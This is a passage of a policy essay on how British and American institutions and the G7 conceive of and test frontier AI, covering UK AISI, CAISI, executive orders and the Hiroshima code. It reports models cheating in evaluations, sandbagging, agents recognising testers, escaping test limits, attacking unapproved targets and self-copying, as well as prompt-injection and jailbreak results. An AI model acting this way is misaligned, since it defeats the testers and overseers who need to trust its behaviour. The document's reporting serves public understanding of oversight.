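The institute's mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI helps to explain why it was set up without powers. It can fulfil that mission by learning what a model can do early enough to warn ministers, even if the company still releases the model. For this it needs skilled staff and early access, but not the power to block a release. The lack of powers becomes a problem when a company disagrees with a serious warning.

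### Staff, money and methods

UK AISI hired researchers, whereas Japan's institute at first employed mainly people who wrote guides. By February 2024 UK AISI had hired 23 researchers in about four months and begun testing models before release, according to the list of publications on its website. In May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests. It now has over 100 technical staff, according to its home page, and they include former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Japanese government puts UK AISI's staff at about 200, which presumably includes non-technical employees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with bringing top technical people into government although it pays less than companies do.

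The institute started with £100 million, but its current budget is harder to establish. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. These sums cover much more than the institute, and the announcement includes no separate figure for it.

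In its first year, the institute chose to test models that seemed likely to match or surpass the best available. In November and December 2024, it published the results of pre-release tests that it and its American counterpart had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

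The institute also publishes its methods. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which several other national institutes and independent testers now use. In June 2026 it added an Engineering Playbook containing parts of the software behind its own tests. UK AISI argues that sharing two years of technical work makes it easier for others to test models well. Publication also lets outsiders check how the institute reaches its results, which matters more when no law defines a proper test.

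Some of the institute's work goes beyond testing, and a government that saw AI only as a tool would have little reason to pay for it. Alignment research aims to make models pursue what people intend. Control research looks for ways to limit the damage if that fails, for example by having another program monitor the model. In February 2026 the institute announced grants for 60 alignment projects, with total funding of £27 million from the government and its partners. It has also worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. From August 2024 it planned safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, with a focus on loss of control.

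### What the tests have found

The findings below come from UK AISI's own summaries of its work in 2026.

| Question | When | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model carry out a whole simulated cyberattack? | Spring | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the institute's multi-step simulations |
| How long are the cyber tasks that models can complete alone? | May | The length was doubling every few months, and the doubling had sped up |
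| How far behind are models with downloadable weights at cyberattacks? | July | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Can an agent work out who is testing it? | April | An agent named the institute, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research |
| Do models cheat in tests? | July | The institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations |
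| Do agents attack targets that nobody approved? | September | In simulations, GPT-6 Astra did so through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models |

The results on cyberattacks and downloadable models would worry a government holding any of the four conceptions, because criminals can use these abilities. The other results concern the model's own behaviour. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people then install. Testers who see an agent do this without permission learn something about its behaviour that a list of its abilities would not include.

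Cheating and awareness of being tested also make the other results less reliable. If a model reaches the right answer by a shortcut, testers cannot tell whether it could have done the task properly. If it recognises a test, it may behave better than it would elsewhere. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 the institute reported on a game that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One side hid it in models and the other tried to find it.

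Testers can also underestimate a model by stopping too early. Most evaluations limit the computation an agent may use, and the institute found that agents could solve harder tasks when it raised the limit. A failed test therefore shows only that the model did not complete the task with that computation limit and those tools.

In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had unexpectedly acted against real people and organisations. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how UK AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its security before resuming most of its work.

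In late November, the institute's directors looked beyond individual models in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which is quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, but described themselves as "highly uncertain". Few government bodies have stated the agent conception so plainly. The directors' uncertainty is reasonable, because evaluations of existing models provide little evidence about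 models that nobody has built.

### From Safety to Security

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A note to readers on UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* gives this date, though the OECD puts the change in January. Some people feared the new name meant ministers would focus on hackers and hostile states and lose interest in AI that acts on its own.

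When ministers renamed the institute, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. This was a smaller loss than it seems, because the institute's list of publications from before the renaming has no entry on bias. The institute also kept studying some effects on society, including whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people, and whether the wording of a question makes a model more likely to flatter the user.

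By April 2024, ten months before it was renamed, the institute had already tested models' abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and how well they worked as autonomous agents. The OECD therefore also overstates the change when it describes the renaming as broadening the institute's mandate to include AI-enabled cyber threats and offensive abilities. The institute did expand its work on crime after the renaming, with studies of fraud and of AI-generated sexual abuse images.

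Tests for autonomous behaviour survived, and the institute has since added to them:

- In March 2025, less than a month after the renaming, it set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control.
- That spring it released RepliBench, which measures the abilities a model would need to copy itself without human help.
- In November 2025 it published alignment tests of three Claude models, including an early version of Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released.
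- In March 2026 it released a test of whether agents can break out of the sealed software environments in which testers run them.
- In April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage research into AI safety.

The official mission has also changed, from minimising surprise to giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The new wording is less striking but involves much the same work. On its own, the word "security" in the institute's name would suggest the tool conception, in which the danger comes from enemies and criminals. The tests are better evidence of how the institute conceives of AI, because it had to pay for them.

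### Seventeen days in 2026

No law requires a company to show UK AISI a model. Companies have voluntarily let British scientists examine some models before they reach the market, which EU officials have no right to do. But a company can withdraw its consent at any time, and in September 2026 the institute found that a foreign government could persuade a company to do so.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cyber policy.

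American officials gave two reasons. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that one official told Politico "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The second reason was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). This reason is easier to defend. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, a government has good grounds for fixing its own systems before more people get access. But that justifies a delay, not a refusal, and American and British testers examined models together before release in 2024.

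The companies did not object, according to Politico reporting summarised in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Anthropic limited the institute's access to another new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. By Kelly's count, Claude Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. That same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments to "pace the frontier". These positions are compatible, because a company may want governments to slow the whole industry and still not want to defy its own government over a foreign laboratory. Even a company that favours state oversight may therefore stop cooperating with such a laboratory when its own government asks.

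The White House then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. The next day, the British Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

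Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the interruption lasted 17 days. This is also the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. By the time it ended, the models launched on 22 September had been available for almost three weeks, so any British tests of them came too late to influence their release.

Without developers' consent, the institute can still test models that are already public, as it did in its April 2024 exercise, and download open models to examine as closely as it likes. But by its own figures, recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. If the institute relied on open models, it would learn about new dangers months after the developers' customers, which would make it harder to minimise surprise.

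Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access. They suggest that it should help British firms become trusted testers of AI, and should do more research on how to check claims about AI systems and how to identify and trace agents. These changes would make the institute more useful in a dispute like the one in September, but British firms, like the institute, would need developers' consent to test an unreleased model.

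Legal power would help more. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company would then have to weigh its British customers against a request from Washington. But the law would give companies no reason to grant access to models they didn't want to sell in Britain, such as those used only inside their American offices.

### Proposals for legal powers

In the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out legislative plans for the session, the incoming Labour government promised suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful models. Two years later, the voluntary system was still in place. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, after OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked another company. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether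 the government was considering statutory requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The government responded on 12 October in three documents with different emphases. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office announced that it would explore stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including protections against loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI wrote that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants to contribute to best practice across the industry, which could later inform formal standards.

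There is a good argument for this restraint. Risks now appear during development, and nobody has agreed on how to manage them, so a legal requirement might lock in a bad method. The argument is weaker against requiring access to models, because a law could give the institute the right to examine a model without prescribing how a developer must build it.

In the speech, Narayan recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with four inspectors. Narayan concluded that a state needs expertise as well as laws. Britain's position on frontier AI is nearly the reverse of its position on factories before 1833, since it has over a hundred experts but no law for them to enforce.

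Within days of the speech, ministers went further than the institute had asked. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported in late October that the government had tabled a new clause to the Bill. In Smith's account, the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The government would no longer need the companies' consent, although it might still struggle to enforce the power against a company with few staff or assets in Britain.

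On 18 November a second Commons committee took a harder line. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of statutory powers to gain access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, controls on models that companies use only internally, and a power to stop dangerous work. Filling these gaps would take Britain past the EU's rules, which let a developer release a frontier model without prior approval, but ministers do not have to follow the committee's recommendations. The committee distinguishes frontier AI from "conventional tools" because it can serve many purposes, a reason that concerns its generality more than its goals. A parliament could therefore adopt strict rules without accepting the agent conception.

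Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, has taken up the institute's concern about control but not yet everything on the committee's list. On 30 November he called for an international agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report incidents quickly, and independent experts can check how developers manage risks. He plans to seek it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Meanwhile, he offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation and asked them to be transparent.

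As of early December 2026, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has not become law. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office said the Bill would bring tougher rules for health, energy and water services, duties for data centres, and reporting of serious attacks within 24 hours, but did not mention powers to inspect AI developers. If ministers keep those powers in the Bill, Britain will deal with loss of control through a law written to protect hospitals and power supplies, which fits the infrastructure conception better than the agent conception. Until such powers become law, a developer can refuse to give the institute a model.

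## The United States: AI as a strategic asset

No federal law in the United States requires developers to give the government models to test, so American officials depend on consent, much as the British do. But they are dealing with companies in their own country, and they have changed their minds about why the models matter. Under President Biden, officials described AI as a technology whose risks people could measure and manage. After President Trump returned in January 2025, they described a race the country had to win. Since June 2026 they have also described AI as a way to break into American computers.

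The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, summarises the latest view, in which AI is both "a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". "Strategic asset" concerns who should have AI more than what AI is, so it is not one of the four conceptions. A country could regard a tool, a product or a power grid as an asset. American texts since 2025 combine the infrastructure conception, in plans for data centres and electricity, with the tool conception, in concerns about who will use the models. These labels are again an interpretation.

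### Measuring and managing risk

The January 2021 law that contains the American definition of AI also told NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write a risk framework. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework two years later. It treats a risk as the probability of an event combined with the harm the event would do. The framework is voluntary and divides an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a firm that buys a program to rank job applicants would decide who is responsible for the program, work out whom it affects, compare how it ranks older and younger applicants, and then fix, restrict or drop it.

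NIST called AI systems "socio-technical", meaning that their risks depend on people and settings as well as on code. This is close to the tool conception, although NIST also wanted developers to test the system itself. NIST's method works best for harms that people have already thought of, because nobody can estimate how likely an unnoticed ability is to cause harm. NIST acknowledged this difficulty by listing emergent risks among the things that are hard to measure.

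Biden went further in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). He invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, and told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their red teaming. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure South Korea later used.

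The order's definition of these models gave three examples of dangerous abilities: helping amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example treats AI as an agent rather than a tool, since tools do not deceive people. Developers reported under the order, but the Commerce Department had not finished its permanent reporting rule when Biden left office.

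The US AI Safety Institute, housed at NIST, did the technical work. Its 2024 strategy was based on the idea that useful AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. That August, NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. In November 2024, the institute set up a task force on national security risks with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, so its security work began before Trump returned to office.

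### A race to win

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three days later, he issued Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told his advisers to write a plan for doing so. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a later White House fact sheet, called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

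*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, compared AI to the space race and argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It called for fewer rules, more data centres and power stations, and exports of American AI to allies. Its chapter on data centres and power, like China's AI Plus programme, treated computing as a foundation of the economy, but American planners expected private companies to do most of the building.

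They also told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework. NIST kept its method of measuring and managing risk, but with fewer harms to measure.

One passage of the plan comes close to the agent conception. It concedes that developers poorly understand how their most advanced systems work inside, which makes the systems hard to predict. The plan treats this as a problem of reliability, because armed forces cannot depend on a system that may behave unexpectedly when lives are at stake. It recommends research into interpreting and controlling models' internal workings. A government that wants dependable weapons can therefore pursue the same research as UK AISI.

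In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a single federal framework to replace them. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ties leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". EU legislators had also worried about diverging local rules, but they responded with a long common law, whereas Trump wanted a light one.

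### What CAISI was for

In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". CAISI remained part of NIST and still relied on voluntary agreements and tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

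The department gave CAISI two tasks that an ordinary safety institute does not have. The first was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, including by looking for backdoors in foreign models. The second was to represent American interests abroad against regulation the department considered burdensome. CAISI therefore had to learn what models can do, as the British institute does, and also track whether American systems were ahead.

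Its best-known test came out on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better overall, and the differences in security were large:

| What CAISI tested | What it found |
|---|---|
| Whether an attacker could hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it read | Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times likelier to obey than the American frontier models |
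| Whether a model would comply with openly malicious requests after a common trick to get round its safeguards | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94%, the American models with 8% |
| Whether a model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models did so four times as often |

A company choosing a model would want to know these things, but part of the gap may come from how CAISI ran the tests. It ran DeepSeek's downloadable models on its own servers, without any filters DeepSeek adds to its own service, but accessed most of the American models through their makers' services. Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He may be right, but this made the report both a security test and an argument for buying American.

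The row on party narratives also has an odd counterpart in China's national standard for chatbots, which requires Chinese companies to check that a chatbot gives acceptable answers about the political system. American officials checked for those same answers in order to warn people about them.

### An asset and an attack vector

By the spring of 2026, models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find unknown software flaws by themselves. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He wrote that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also brings "new national security considerations". Much of the order concerns ordinary computer defence. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with willing companies to find software flaws and distribute repairs. It also directs other agencies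 to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

A model that can find a flaw helps the attacker who exploits it and the engineer who repairs it. If everybody gets the model on the same day, the attacker has the advantage, because a hospital takes longer to repair its systems than a criminal takes to break in. Trump's answer was to let defenders have the model first, in steps:

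1. Officials develop classified benchmarks of what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
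4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. A draft had asked for up to 90 days before public release. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives objected that this would slow their products. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) interprets the shorter period as a concession to industry. Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

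| | Biden's Order 14110 (2023) | Trump's Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | At first, those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those the NSA director designates after classified cyber tests |
| What developers do | Report on training, security and red teaming | May offer the government early access |
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
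| Dangers named for these models | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| NIST's part | Wrote the guidelines for testing | One of several agencies that the lead departments consult |

Trump's method is better in one respect, because the NSA tests ability directly, whereas Biden, like the EU and South Korea, used computation as a stand-in for it. But the NSA tests only hacking ability, so a model that was good at designing pathogens or deceiving its operators but poor at hacking would not qualify.

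The Congressional Research Service compares the order's approach to controls on dual-use goods, such as sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses. Export officials worry about who gets a laser, and do not have to consider whether it might act on its own. The order's section on crime also treats AI as a tool. Trump told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, including people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. The office agent that deleted five years of customer records would interest neither the NSA nor the prosecutors, since nobody meant any harm and the model may not have been good at hacking.

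Officials were more careful about the AI they bought for their own use. In a national security memorandum of 5 June, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Trump wanted the most advanced models to be widely available to national security staff, but only if the systems were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This condition implies that some systems may not be controllable. Outside the security agencies, NIST also continued to measure AI performance. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July the agency introduced a service that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas.

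### From "artificial" to "super"

In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

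Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Statutes and existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. Trump gave SI the 2021 statute's definition of artificial intelligence and set no minimum level of ability. The term therefore covers a spam filter, which makes predictions for an objective that people set, as well as the most capable model in the world.

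Most people in the field use "superintelligence" differently, to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has warned that people could hardly control a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Trump came close to this meaning in early December, when he said the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

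Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI to Congress and to consider whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. On 6 December Giella was still using the definition in the 2021 statute. Congress may not want a new one, since Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed that from next year Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence.

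NIST changed its website within a day. A page first published in 2017 and now titled *Super intelligence* describes the agency's research, testing and standards work as "super intelligence efforts". By late November CAISI had become CAISSI. Elsewhere, usage is mixed between "AI" and "super intelligence". Giella found that a State Department page introduced one project as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times further down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

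The Pentagon went furthest, renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, with a new logo and web address. In the announcement, reproduced in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), Cameron Stanley, speaking for the office, described using "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure military superiority. According to the announcement, existing programmes and partnerships would continue uninterrupted. Some experts found the term "more aspirational than accurate", as Terrill put it in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

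### The accord of 29 September

On the day he signed the order, Trump also met the heads of leading AI companies, who signed an accord with the White House. Stanciuc saw six signatures beside the president's on a page that he posted online: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stanciuc took the page for part of the order, but Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the accord was a separate document.

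TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) treats the industry accord as a safety agreement, while Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a framework for self-regulation. Both call it voluntary, and unlike the EU's Code of Practice, it has no law behind it. That was intentional, since the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

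A few days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its members were to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The post also had Clayton lead broad discussions on domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). A president who saw AI mainly as a consumer product would probably not have chosen the head of the intelligence services.

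### Is a new word a new conception?

The renaming changed almost none of the signs that reveal a government's conception of AI. The definition is the same, and the order gives companies no new duties and testers no new powers. As with the renaming of Britain's institute, the work is better evidence than the label, and CAISSI's work points to a conception of AI as a tool. In November it asked for public comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much more a person can do with a model than without it, for example how much further a novice gets in planning a biological attack. Such tests measure a danger that comes from the person using the model.

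Officials' reasons for the new name include a claim about AI. In the order, as Giella quotes it, they write that frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". This could suggest a different view, that the systems are minds of some kind. But in the next sentence they write that the systems "amplify human ingenuity", as a good tool does. The White House took a word that researchers associate with losing control of AI and used it to praise American products.

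The new name could still have legal effects later. If Congress adopted a new definition, it could alter laws that fund research and authorise NIST's work on standards. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the Wiley analysis, expects Kratsios's proposal to reflect his September speech to the UN Security Council, which stressed growth and discovery and argued against new international bodies that could hold back innovation. Wiley also warns that federal language may drift away from international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes, which still refer to AI.

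More immediately, legislators who want rules for the most dangerous systems now have to explain first that they do not mean the same thing by "superintelligence" as the executive branch. When Senator Bernie Sanders called in early December for a ban on superintelligence, he meant systems that would surpass people, but federal usage is so broad that the ban would also cover spam filters. Lieu is trying to avoid this confusion by promising to reserve the term for the highest level of ability.

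### Speed, secrecy and cooperation

Defenders of the voluntary approach argue that it is fast. A 90-day review is a long time for companies that release models every few months, and if the United States is in a race, delay puts it at a disadvantage. The short review also gets new models sooner to hospitals and banks, which need them for defence. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to find the risks. UK AISI found that testers who stop too early can underestimate a model.

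Secrecy also has a good justification. If the NSA published its hacking tests, attackers would learn which techniques the government fears most, and the questions would soon end up in training data and become useless. That is a reason to hide the questions, but critics want to see the results. UK AISI has reported how well named models carry out simulated cyberattacks without publishing the attacks. The White House finished its framework for the voluntary tests in August but did not publish even that.

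Because of this, the public record has become lopsided. CAISI publishes figures on how often a DeepSeek model obeys malicious requests, but outsiders have no right to see what the government found when it tested an unreleased American model. The problem partly predates Trump's return to office, since the 2024 agreements had no provision for publication either. The centre still publishes drafts on how to test, so outsiders can at least criticise its methods. Military AI has the same problem. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts urged the renamed Pentagon office to tell the public as much as its predecessor did.

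The argument from cooperation has the most evidence. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a program that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other techniques to take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. An inspector with a warrant might also have found them, but probably without help from OpenAI's engineers.

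OpenAI wanted to know about those flaws because they threatened its own customers. Voluntary testing is less useful when a finding would delay a launch. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June order could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part or if officials draw the criteria too narrowly. It adds that the order came without dedicated funding, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Some members of Congress want to require testing before release for certain models.

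The government has more power than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service reports that by July 2026 the government had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, and it suggests that Congress consider this episode alongside the voluntary scheme. An American developer that declines to volunteer cannot look up the penalty, as it could in Europe, but it has reason to think it might face one.

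## The Hiroshima process

The White House can expect an American company to take a request for early access to a model seriously, but no government has that kind of influence over developers everywhere. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies whose meetings the EU also attends, tried to agree on what all developers should do voluntarily. Its leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process on 19 May at their summit in Hiroshima, during Japan's yearlong presidency of the group.

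G7 members released draft principles on 13 October, and the European Commission gave the public one week to comment on them, according to the law firm Covington (2023). On 30 October, the day Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed two finished texts. The International Guiding Principles contain eleven points. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* expands them into eleven actions for developers of the most advanced systems. In December, ministers included both texts in a wider package with a study of generative AI's risks and some joint projects.

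### A text for Brussels and Washington

In October 2023 the EU was negotiating an AI law with fines, while the United States had no general AI law and had recently obtained promises from AI companies. A treaty would have forced at least one of them to change course. The G7 avoided this by making its code of conduct voluntary and stating that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to implementing it.

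Under the code, developers also act while governments work on "more enduring" rules, so each side could fit it into its own approach to governing AI. In a Reuters story carried by Rappler, the European Commission's Věra Jourová called it a bridge until regulation was in place. American officials took a similar view at the time, and the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* described the companies' promises as only a first step towards binding obligations. Japan, which already governed AI by guidance, could just as well treat the code as permanent.

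According to CSIS, Japan wanted such a text because it cannot set standards through its companies' market position, as the United States can, or drive global standard-setting, as the EU can. It aimed instead for interoperability, so that work a company does under one country's rules would also be useful under another's. This requires countries to agree on core principles but not to adopt identical laws. As the only Asian member of the G7, and a fairly neutral one, Japan was well placed to broker that agreement. Because the risk chapters of Japanese strategy papers begin with the country's international contribution, CSIS concludes that Japan's AI strategy focuses more on interoperability than on reducing AI risks at home.

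### The eleven actions

The table sorts the code's actions by the conception of AI that each fits best. The labels are an interpretation, and the G7 did not use them.

| | What developers should do | Closest conception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test systems and reduce risks before and after release | Product, with one agent risk on the list of things to test |
| 2 | Look for flaws, incidents and misuse after release | Product and tool |
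| 3 | Publish what a system can do, its limits, and its appropriate and inappropriate uses | Product and tool |
| 4 | Share information on risks and incidents with companies, governments and researchers | Product, though it includes "unintended capabilities" |
| 5 | Adopt and disclose risk management policies | None in particular |
| 6 | Protect models against theft, including by insiders | Tool, since the danger lies in who gets the model |
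| 7 | Mark AI-generated content, for example with watermarks | Product |
| 8 | Put research on risks first | Any |
| 9 | Develop AI for problems such as climate change, health and education | Tool |
| 10 | Help to write international standards, and use them | Product |
| 11 | Manage data quality, and protect personal data and intellectual property | Product |

Most of this would be familiar to a maker of lifts or toys, but unlike under EU product law, nobody signs a declaration of conformity and no inspector can take a system off the market for ignoring the code. The code mentions infrastructure mainly when listing risks. Developers should consider whether a system could interfere with critical infrastructure, and whether one event could set off a chain reaction across a whole city or field of activity.

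Under action 4 of the code, developers share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". In G7 and OECD usage, "AI actors" are the people and organisations that build or use AI, so the phrase concerns misuse, though it is easy to misread as describing a model that circumvents its own safeguards.

### Models that copy themselves

The agent conception is clearest in a single line of action 1, according to which developers designing tests should pay attention to the risk of models "making copies of themselves" or training other models. Both would weaken human control. If a model has installed itself on another computer, switching off the original does not stop the copy. If models train their successors, people may no longer know how the newest one came to behave as it does.

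The wording of this line is the best evidence that it came from the commitments seven American companies made to the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to test their models for a list of dangers. The list, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), includes "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves". All five of its headings reappear in the G7 code, some almost word for word. For instance, both texts say that hacking abilities might have useful defensive applications and be appropriate to include in a system. Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, says in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code builds on the July commitments.

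The self-copying risk therefore probably entered the G7 talks from the American side, after American companies had accepted it as a concern. Japanese officials probably knew about it beforehand. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the US government consulted Japan and 19 other countries about the commitments, which it wanted to complement Japan's work in the G7. The words about training other models are not in the July list. Somebody added them during the talks, but it is unclear from the text who did.

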